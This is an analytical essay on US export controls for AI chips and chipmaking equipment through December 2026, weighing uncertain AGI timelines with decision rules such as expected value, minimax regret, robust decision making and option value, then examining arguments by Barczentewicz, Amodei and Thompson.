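# Choosing AI chip export controls when AI timelines are uncertain: scenarios, regret and option value

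## What chip controls restrict and what an AI timeline is

Export controls on AI chips require companies to get a licence from the US government before supplying China with the processors that train and run artificial intelligence, or with the machines that make those processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of these rules. Many also bind companies in other countries, because BIS claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology.

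BIS has mostly defended the controls on military grounds. A second argument is that AI systems far more powerful than today's may arrive within a few years, and a country short of chips when they do will be at a serious disadvantage. Opponents answer that controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would leave the United States with less influence over Chinese AI later. Both claims could be right at different dates, so the case for the controls depends in part on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI here means AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasters' estimates of when it will arrive differ by more than twenty years.

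### Compute and the ways to restrict it

Compute is the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems. To train a model, a developer passes enormous amounts of text, code and images through it in batches, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each batch. Training the largest models takes many thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Running a trained model also takes chips, because each answer must be computed, and the number needed grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. A country with few chips might train or steal a strong model and still be able to run only a small number of copies. The capacity to run models has become more important as companies use them for AI research, where more copies can mean faster progress.

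Chip controls limit the sale of finished AI chips. BIS has to distinguish processors that matter for AI from ordinary ones, and it has changed how it does so. In 2023 it replaced a test based on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, with one based on performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Finished chips are small, valuable and easy to move, so some get past a sales ban. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which BIS had not approved for export to China, turned up in at least two data centres linked to Megaspeed, a company the US has since blacklisted.

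Equipment controls work one stage earlier, on the machines and parts that a factory needs to make advanced chips. The critical machine is the lithography scanner, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The leading supplier is the Dutch firm ASML. The Netherlands has barred ASML since 2019 from selling China its best scanners, which use extreme-ultraviolet light, and in 2023 it extended the bar to the top models of the older deep-ultraviolet type (Hindustan Times, *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*). SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, uses older machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950, but industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer are usable, against a usual 80%. China can therefore still make AI chips, but at a higher cost and in smaller numbers than it could with the barred tools. A ban on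 chip sales alone gives Chinese firms a stronger reason to indigenise, which means replacing foreign chips and chipmaking equipment with their own. A ban on equipment makes this harder.

High-bandwidth memory is a component of AI chips. A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers mount stacks of this very fast memory right beside it. If a Chinese company has a good processor design but cannot get the memory, its chip will sit idle much of the time. The US control list covers the memory separately from processors. Restricting it works somewhat like an equipment control, since it affects the chips China makes for itself.

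Remote access is the use of chips that stay in somebody else's data centre, usually by renting capacity there. For years this seemed to fall outside the rules. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so exports nothing, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that, as a result, Chinese companies could apparently rent time abroad on the most advanced chips, which they could not lawfully buy, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

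### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

BIS issued the first two rules on 7 October 2022 to restrict China's purchases of certain semiconductor and supercomputer items. On 17 October 2023, it added the new performance test, covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop shipments from reaching China through third parties. BIS has said that the 2022 and 2023 rules together were meant to limit China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. On 2 December 2024, it published two more rules, including *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that exporters may supply only under special restrictions. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024)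 says the aim was to further impair China's capacity to produce advanced semiconductors.

The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have created a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries, and it also covered the weights of some closed AI models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it later loosened the chip controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions on volume, testing and buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved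 H200 shipments to China*. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive told analysts that the shipments had stopped but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

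By then BIS had begun tightening controls again. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre worldwide that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

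Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten equipment controls after a period of negotiation with allies, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. None of the three is law yet, though Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. An administration can rewrite a BIS rule within months, as the H200 episode showed, but a statute would bind later presidents until Congress changed it. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says this is part of the reason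 supporters favour the bills.

### What a timeline forecasts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Careful forecasters spread probability over a range of years and often summarise it by the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The date means little unless the forecaster defines AGI, and definitions vary widely.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of increasingly demanding milestones. The first is the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where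 a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The highest is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Only this last milestone resembles AGI in the sense of AI that can do most economically valuable work, and it leaves open how soon machines would take over physical jobs.

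Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, asks instead about the "first general AI system". According to a summary by the aggregator Longterm Wiki, the criteria include passing a hard version of the Turing test, scoring highly on tests of knowledge and coding, and having enough robotic skill to assemble a detailed model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses another demanding standard: AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone with a single settled view of AI progress could therefore give quite different dates in answer to these three questions.

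| Forecaster and date | What arrives | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, March 2026, in a copy at Longterm Wiki | First general AI system | September 2032 | None stated |
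| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI by the panel's standard | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median panellist gave 80% |

Metaculus's own question list still showed nearly the same date, October 2032, in late July 2026.

The newest of these forecasts has also moved the most. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines became only slightly shorter in August, when Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range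 of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

It is unclear how far one report should move a forecast. Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues give dates for the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, so their conclusion does not depend on a single curve. But they wrote in haste and warned of possible modelling errors, and outsiders cannot fully check METR's evidence. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi accepts the direction of the update but still puts the chance of a superhuman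 AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects much more of it. He argues that the usual forecasts extrapolate from benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. OpenAI's data on its own research work show that the length of task its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario projected. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from benchmark charts, but a weaker one to METR's findings, which concern Anthropic. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The longer forecasts do not take account of the METR report, because the Institute's panel answered in the spring and the Metaculus figures date from July at the latest. These forecasts may well have shortened since.

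For choosing a policy, three bands capture most of this disagreement. In short timelines, AGI arrives by the end of 2028, about two years from December 2026. In medium timelines it arrives between 2029 and 2035, and in long timelines it arrives after 2035 or never. The AI Futures forecast leans towards the short band, the Metaculus forecast falls in the medium band and the Institute's median falls in the long band, though they are not all forecasting the same thing.

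### Why the date matters for chip controls

Controls create a temporary gap in compute between American and Chinese developers. The gap's value depends on what happens in AI while it lasts, and the lost sales and the growth of China's own chip industry accumulate the longer the controls are kept. Suppose a set of controls keeps Chinese developers well short of compute from 2028 until 2032. If AGI arrives in 2029, the United States has its advantage when it matters most. If AGI arrives in 2040, the gap closed eight years earlier, and the United States has meanwhile lost sales and strengthened Chinese industry. These drawbacks are already visible. China supplied 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, money that helps fund the research keeping Western toolmakers ahead. Local suppliers' share of the Chinese market for chipmaking machines has grown from less than 10% in 2021 to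 more than 25% in 2026, according to an estimate from the broker Bernstein cited by Hindustan Times. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes both the benefit and the drawback of controls. It cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips could help widen the American lead in AI models through 2027, as well as Chinese analysts who think demand for affordable AI could speed the move to domestic chips.

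Some of the benefit of chip controls does not depend on AGI. If scarce compute hampers Chinese weapons development or cyber operations in 2027, the controls have achieved part of their stated military purpose whatever happens later. An AI timeline also gives only the date when AGI first exists somewhere, and China may not have it until later. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe even the weights. Such a theft would immediately erase most of the lead in training, and the compute gap would then matter mainly for how many copies each side could run.

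## How to choose a policy when the forecasts are disputed

Officials have to set chip controls before forecasters agree on when AGI will arrive. They can still estimate how each policy would turn out if AGI came early, late or never. They must then decide how to weigh a good result in one case against a bad result in another. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for this, which can lead to different policy choices from the same estimates.

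### Controlling too little and controlling too much

*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column by William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, describes two ways export policy can fail. The column was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. Controls that are too loose let adversaries obtain goods that add to their military power, while controls that are too tight cut a country's own companies off from sales that pay for their next products. Tight controls also drive foreign buyers to other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop substitutes, which may be inferior at first and better later.

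Reinsch says that buyers and rivals have already responded in this way to US controls on night-vision equipment, communications satellites, high-performance computers, encryption, semiconductors and the machines that make them. He does not measure how much the controls contributed in each case, so his list is better evidence that the error is possible than that it is likely. He faults supporters of strict controls for assuming that American technology will always be better than everyone else's, and supporters of free export for overlooking how much will reach China and Russia through careless vetting of customers or smuggling. Such leaks mattered less when the United States had no close rival.

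Which error is worse depends partly on when AGI arrives. Controlling too little is likely to do more harm if it comes soon, and controlling too much if it comes late. A government can also make both errors at once if it bans chip sales but leaves rented access open, as the United States apparently did for years. This gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market while still letting Chinese developers use the best American chips.

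Reinsch ultimately prefers to "run faster", which means working to stay ahead rather than holding a rival back. A decision rule can compare only the policies it is given, so an analyst who lists only stricter and looser controls will miss this option.

### Expected value and where the probabilities come from

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski sets out the standard ingredients of a decision: the available policies, the scenarios that might be true, and a payoff u(a, s) for each policy *a* in each scenario *s*. The analyst can first discard any dominated policy, meaning one that another policy matches or beats in every scenario and beats in at least one. Decision theorists agree on this step, but it seldom leaves only one policy.

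A farmer faces a smaller version of the same problem when choosing a crop before knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry. The payoffs below are invented.

| Crop | Payoff in a wet summer | Payoff in a dry summer | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Wheat | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Barley | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

No crop dominates another. The oldest rule for choosing among them, which dates from the 1700s, is expected value. It multiplies each payoff by the probability p(s) of its scenario and adds the results:

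EV(a) = sum over all s of p(s) × u(a, s)

If the chance of a dry summer is 25%, maize has an expected value of 7.5, wheat 6.25 and barley 5.25, so the farmer should plant maize. Wheat becomes the best choice once the chance of a dry summer passes about 43%, and barley once it passes 50%.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in the RAND report *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, accept that maximising expected value is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold. But they doubt that anyone has usable probabilities for the distant future. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer led an expert panel that predicted what the world would look like in 1984, 2000 and beyond. Of eight specific projections for 2000, seven did not come true as the panel had imagined them. The panel expected regional weather control, mining on the Moon and a landing on Mars, among other things.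 Lempert, Popper and Bankes also expect interested parties to pick whichever probabilities favour the policy they already want, since the evidence rarely rules those probabilities out.

One panel from 1964 is weak evidence of how well today's forecasters can predict the next two or three years. But we don't need it to see the disagreement about AI timelines, since the forecasts are more than twenty years apart. An analyst who wants an expected value must choose between them or combine them.

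Averaging disputed forecasts can mislead, as Manski explains. Climate scientists often average the projections of several models, partly because policymakers want a single number and partly because the average has matched past climate better than the models did on average. That better match may be due to algebra alone, because when forecasts differ, the squared error of their average is always lower than the mean of their squared errors. Suppose one forecaster says that AGI will arrive in 2028, another says 2048, and it arrives in 2060. Their squared errors are 1,024 and 144, with a mean of 584. Their average forecast, 2038, has a lower squared error of 484, but it is still 22 years off, while the second forecast is 12 years off.

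Defenders of expected value can answer that people who refuse to state probabilities still act on them implicitly. A farmer who plants barley to get the best average result acts as if a dry summer were at least as likely as a wet one. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) proves something similar for a planner who knows the value of the current policy but only a range for the value of a proposed one. If she uses minimax regret, a rule that contains no probabilities, she makes the same choice as someone whose best estimate is the midpoint of the range.

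Disputed probabilities can still be useful if the analyst asks how much they would have to change to alter the recommendation, as Lempert, Popper and Bankes suggest doing whenever a study relies on them. Suppose maize is the best crop unless the chance of a dry summer is above 50%. Two forecasters who put that chance at 10% and 40% should both plant maize, but two who put it at 40% and 55% should plant different crops, even though their estimates are closer. The size of the disagreement between AI forecasters therefore matters less than whether a policy's break-even probability lies between their estimates.

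### Maximin and minimax regret

Some rules need no probabilities at all. Maximin, which comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, looks at the worst payoff each policy could bring and picks the policy for which that payoff is highest:

choose *a* to maximise (min over s of u(a, s))

Under maximin, the farmer plants barley, whose payoff is never below 5. The rule suits a decision-maker who could not survive a very bad result, but it can make evidence useless. In the comparison from *Using Ordinal Voting*, the proposed policy could always turn out worse than the current one, so maximin favors the current policy regardless of the data. With AI timelines, a single scenario can also determine the whole decision. If an early AGI would go badly under every policy, maximin selects the policy that makes this scenario slightly less bad, even if that policy does enormous harm in all the others.

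The statistician Leonard Savage, who discussed Wald's approach in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), is the source of the version that uses regret. Regret is the payoff of the best available policy in a scenario minus the payoff of the policy chosen:

regret(a, s) = (max over b of u(b, s)) − u(a, s)

Here *b* runs through every available policy, including *a* itself. Minimax regret then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

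choose *a* to minimise (max over s of regret(a, s))

In a wet summer the best crop is maize, with 10, so the regrets are 0 for maize, 3 for wheat and 5 for barley. In a dry summer the best is barley, with 6, so the regrets are 6 for maize, 2 for wheat and 0 for barley. Wheat's largest regret is 3, compared with 5 for barley and 6 for maize, so the farmer plants wheat. If the chance of a dry summer is 25%, the farmer would therefore plant a different crop under each of the three rules: expected value, maximin and minimax regret.

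A scenario that is terrible whatever the government does causes little regret, because no policy would have helped much. Minimax regret therefore depends mainly on scenarios in which the choice of policy makes a large difference. Planners have used it for solid-waste systems, cuts in greenhouse gases and flood defences, as the references in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) show. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes minimax as the most widely used approach in theoretical work on policy choice since a 2004 paper by Manski. It acknowledges that regret has no obvious concrete meaning, though one can read the worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay for choosing wrongly. For chip controls, it would still be unclear whom to compensate, because American chipmakers and the American military would lose from different mistakes.

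Critics object that the rule ignores probabilities, so the farmer would plant wheat even if dry summers came once in a thousand years. Manski's framework partly answers this objection. The list of scenarios is subjective, but the analyst should base it on plausible theory and available data rather than choose it arbitrarily. This excludes wild possibilities, but a scenario such as AGI in 2027 then counts either as much as any other date or not at all, and the recommended policy may depend on whether it is included. Where forecasters disagree about whether a date is credible, the analyst should run the comparison with and without it.

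More oddly, adding an option can change how the rule ranks the existing ones. Suppose a merchant offers the farmer millet, which pays 0 in a wet summer and 10 in a dry one. The best payoff in a dry summer rises from 6 to 10, which doubles wheat's largest regret to 6. Barley's stays at 5, and millet's is 10. Under the rule, the farmer should now switch from wheat to barley because of a crop she won't plant. Under expected value or maximin, a new option may rank first, but it can't change the order of the existing ones.

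Lempert, Popper and Bankes report that Savage offered his rule as a practical rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities and who can find an option whose largest possible loss they would accept. He did not claim that it finds the best option. On this view, the farmer has a sound reason to plant wheat if a regret of 3 would not ruin her, whatever else the merchant sells. The defence is reasonable, but it gives the rule less authority than the rule tends to get in published regret tables. Anyone who wants a particular result could change the answer by adding an extreme policy to the list. A careful analyst will include only policies that the government could realistically adopt, and check whether dropping one of them changes the answer.

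Savage also noticed a difficulty with using his rule for group decisions. An opinion counts the same however many people hold it, and members can sway the result by misstating their beliefs. With AI timelines, one forecaster who predicts an extreme date could influence the choice as much as a large panel that agrees on a moderate one.

### Manski's case for minimax regret in public policy

Manski defends minimax regret as a way to decide without first settling which theory is true. When several theories fit the data equally well, researchers often pick the simplest and recommend whatever policy suits it. Manski thinks this produces fragile claims that a policy is optimal. In a 2021 study, he, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio instead treated each of several climate models as possibly correct and used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The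 same approach suits AI timelines, since the forecasts rest on different models of progress and nobody yet knows which is right.

He also argues that regret is a better way to account for errors than conventional statistical tests. A standard test limits the chance of one kind of error, usually adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, without accounting for how much harm each error would cause. Regret is calculated the same way for both errors. When a planner decides using sample data, her regret in a given scenario is the probability that she chooses wrongly multiplied by the loss if she does. An export official who refuses to impose a control until someone proves that it works is using something like the conventional test, because she guards against controlling too much without considering how much harm controlling too little would cause.

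Minimax regret can also favour dividing a choice. Suppose the farmer can split her land between maize and barley, and that, depending on the summer, maize is better by up to 5 or barley by up to 6. Manski's formula gives barley 6 ÷ (6 + 5), or about 55%, of the land and maize the rest. The largest regret is then about 2.7 in either kind of summer, compared with 5 if she plants only barley. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that with two options and real doubt about which is better, the minimax-regret choice is always a mixture. A planner who cannot split the decision would have to pick by a weighted random draw, which few governments would do openly.

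BIS can take a middle course by licensing some chips and refusing others, but the effects may not be proportional to the number of chips sold. Selling China half as many chips might still let a leading developer there train a frontier model, while the lost sales would already be driving Chinese buyers towards Huawei. A partial restriction could then lead to more regret than either extreme, so the farmer's calculation alone is not enough to justify a compromise.

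The most attractive feature of Manski's approach is that society decides what to value and researchers say which scenarios are credible. He admits that it can justify calling a policy reasonable but not optimal. It works well in medicine, one of his main examples, where people broadly agree that survival is good and can measure it. The payoffs of chip controls are much harder to agree on. People who accept the same timeline may still disagree about how many billions of dollars in lost sales a one-year lead in AI is worth, and minimax regret doesn't settle that.

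### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts with the policies and uses a computer to search for the circumstances in which each would fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with the usual practice of using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. By Lempert and Popper's account, the method grew out of their research at RAND in the early 1990s on climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to markets, and their colleague Steve Bankes's work on how imperfect computer models could inform policy.

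In the procedure from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, analysts first list the uncertain factors outside the decision-maker's control, the actions she could take, the relationships that link actions to results, and the measures by which different people would judge those results. For chip controls, the uncertain factors would include the date of AGI and how fast China builds its own chip industry. One relationship would be the effect of a compute shortage on Chinese models.

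The analysts then write a program that calculates the result of any policy under any combination of these factors. They run the candidate policies through a large and varied set of futures, calculate the regret of each, and look for a policy whose regret stays small in most futures and by most of the measures. They can calculate regret as the difference between a policy's payoff and the best payoff available in that future, as Savage did, or divide that difference by the best payoff. Dividing makes sense when falling $100 short matters more if the best payoff was $200 than if it was $1 million.

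Next the analysts try to break the policy that looks best. The computer searches for futures in which it does badly, and experts propose surprises that the program left out. The analysts revise the policy to cope with the failures they find, test the new version against the others, and repeat. The revised policy is often adaptive, meaning it specifies in advance what the government will watch and how it will respond. The decision-maker should then have a policy that does acceptably well in many futures and a description of the futures in which it does not, so that she knows what risk she accepts by choosing it.

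Scenario planning, a much older practice, also rejects single forecasts. Its practitioners usually write three or four detailed stories about the future, which can be very useful. Managers at Shell, for example, responded quickly to the fall in oil prices in the early 1980s because they had already thought through scenarios that included one. But Lempert, Popper and Bankes point out that any small set of stories is arbitrary, and that scenario planning has no systematic way to compare policies across them. People are also drawn to stories about one dramatic event and may neglect slow changes. In the debate over chip controls, the sudden arrival of AGI makes a better story than a decade of gradual progress in Chinese lithography, but the policy has to cope with both. Robust decision making covers far more combinations, and its developers would rather include some implausible futures than leave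 out one that matters.

The weak point of the robustness test is the word "acceptable". There may be a policy that keeps regret below 3 across the scenarios but none that keeps it below 2, so the analyst has to choose a threshold. Advocates can reply that the threshold is explicit, and that anyone can change it and see which policies still pass, whereas expected value hides its judgements in a single total. That is fair, but it doesn't help when two policies fail in different futures, say one if AGI comes in 2028 and the other if it comes in 2040. Someone must then decide which failure would be worse or more likely, and so needs a rough probability after all.

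The method's results also depend on its inputs. In their 2003 book, Lempert, Popper and Bankes demonstrated the method on the question of how the world economy can grow without ruining the environment. They began with a single policy, a pollution tax, and warned that so few options could not support practical recommendations. They also acknowledged that there were no accepted standards for judging programs that generate futures. Searching a million futures is no better than considering a handful of scenarios if all the futures share the same mistaken assumption about how compute affects AI progress.

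Some decision-makers have good reason not to want robustness. Lempert, Popper and Bankes give the example of entrepreneurs or national leaders who regard a missed chance to overturn the existing order as the real failure, and who care most about the few futures in which huge gains are possible. An official who believes that the first country to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage may think the same way, and would see little value in a policy that does tolerably well in the other futures.

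### Option value

The rules so far treat the policy decision as a single, final choice, but a government can often take a smaller step now and decide the rest later, when it knows more. Option value is the value of keeping that later choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry developed it independently in the same year. Their typical case was wild land that someone could develop at any time but never restore.

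The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis names three conditions that must all hold for waiting to have option value: the step is irreversible, its costs or benefits are uncertain, and waiting offers a chance to learn more. If the step is reversible, the government can take it now and correct it later. If the results are certain, there is nothing to learn. If the information will arrive only after the government has to decide, waiting for it is pointless.

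Suppose a government could dam a valley for a benefit of 10. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 16 or nothing, and a survey will show which in a year. The valley is worth 8 on average, so if the government had to decide now or never, it would build the dam. But suppose it can wait for the survey, and the delay reduces the dam's benefit to 9. It will then keep the valley if the valley is worth 16 and build the dam if the valley is worth nothing. The average of 16 and 9 is 12.5, which is 2.5 more than the benefit of building now.

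In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought similar reasoning to a wide audience in a book about business investment. A company, for example, may gain by postponing a factory that it could not resell. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examined how their option value relates to the earlier one, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) shows that the two measure different things. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version, which economists call quasi-option value, is the value of learning for a government that has already decided to wait. In the valley it is 3.5, which is the 12.5 the government can expect with the survey minus the 9 it would get by waiting a year and then building the dam without one. Dixit and Pindyck's version is the net gain from waiting, which is only 2.5 because it also subtracts what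 is lost by delaying. The net gain is the relevant figure for deciding whether to act now.

A government that refuses a chip sale can approve it later, but it cannot get chips back once they are sold. Refusing is not necessarily the cautious choice, though, because it may also have irreversible effects. If a ban leads China to build chip factories and train engineers, lifting the ban later will not undo that. The argument for waiting depends on which loss is larger and how soon useful information will come. That information can come quickly, as in November 2026, when METR's report on Anthropic changed some forecasters' expectations within weeks.

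Lempert, Popper and Bankes generally favour adaptive policies, but they warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be flexible to put off a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. They add that inflexibility can sometimes force concessions from others. Flexibility can similarly weaken export controls, which depend partly on allies' cooperation. A Dutch government that expects Washington to reverse itself within a year has less reason to accept losses at ASML, so a rule that BIS can easily rewrite may achieve less while it is in force than a law that BIS cannot change.

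## Two scenarios: transformative AI within three years or after ten

Mikołaj Barczentewicz wrote the issue brief *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research centre, in March 2025, when the new Trump administration was deciding what to do with the controls it had inherited. He asks which policy would suit each of two forecasts about "transformative" AI, a term he leaves undefined, but he does not recommend a policy.

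In the early scenario, transformative AI arrives within two or three years, while China still depends on foreign chips. Controls would then limit how much advanced AI China could run, even if Chinese developers had built or copied the models. Most AI chips are used for running models rather than training them. Dylan Patel, of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2025 that Meta had about 400,000 AI processors and had used only 16,000 of them to train its Llama model (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*).

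In the late scenario, transformative AI takes ten years or more, and by then China has probably built an advanced chip industry. The controls will have cost companies such as Nvidia revenue and hurried China towards self-sufficiency. The evidence on revenue is mixed. SemiAnalysis found that American makers of chipmaking equipment replaced their lost Chinese orders with orders from elsewhere within a few quarters, and that their first two years under the controls were among their best ever, although some politicians had claimed they faced a "death spiral". Two years of results are weak evidence about a decade, however. Nvidia loses sales, but some of the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

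The brief has no scenario for transformative AI arriving between three and ten years out. Counted from March 2025, the early scenario ends in early 2028 and the late one begins in 2035. The Metaculus forecast of 2032 falls between them. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who appeared on the podcast with Patel, guessed that the decisive moment would come in 2030 or a little later, which is also between them. ICLE quotes this guess in its discussion of the late scenario, although 2030 was only five years away.

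Barczentewicz also starts with two questions, how soon transformative AI will come and how good China's own chips will be when it does, but then treats them as one. Two possible answers to each would give four cases, but he leaves out the one in which AI comes late and Chinese chips are still poor, so the controls keep working, and the one in which AI comes early but China already has enough chips. His own evidence doesn't rule out either. SMIC was selling fairly advanced chips by July 2022 at the latest, without the best lithography machines, yet the controls held its output of them to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands.

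### Amodei, Thompson and Patel

Barczentewicz takes the case for strict controls from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, just after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had come close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost. Many people had concluded that chips mattered less than they had thought. Amodei argued that cheaper training does not lead companies to buy fewer chips, because they put the savings into smarter models. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He therefore expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would still take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

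Amodei argued that American companies would certainly have those chips, but that it was uncertain whether China would. If China did, both countries would have such AI, and China might direct more of it to military use. If China did not, the United States and its allies would have it alone, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He did not think smuggling would close the gap. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion, but purchases of $100 billion are much harder to hide.

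Most of the value in this argument comes from the lasting lead, which Amodei calls only a possibility and which the theft of a model would shrink. His date is also open to doubt, because he runs a company that competes with DeepSeek. Lambert advised taking such forecasts seriously but adding a few years to account for the forecasters' incentives. As of December 2026, Amodei's window has a year left. He does not discuss what controls would achieve if AI took until 2040, and his remark that Chinese chips will not compete "any time soon" covers only the near future.

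ICLE's main sceptic is Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. He argued on 27 January 2025 that denying China chips may help in the short term but in the long run encourages rivals in chips and chipmaking equipment, where the United States is dominant. He also thought the controls had led DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently. Its engineers had set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, which made sense only because the version they could buy legally had a slower connection. Amodei disagreed and credited DeepSeek's talent. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's problem is the bans on advanced chips and has never been money. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can suffer from a shortage and also learn from it.

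Thompson is an awkward example of the late scenario, however, because in the same article he asked himself whether AGI was close and answered, "It definitely seems like it." A month later, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting Huawei order chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most advanced ones. Washington would also close the loopholes in its equipment controls. Chinese developers would then keep using Nvidia's software, Huawei would need SMIC less, and SMIC would struggle to improve without foreign equipment.

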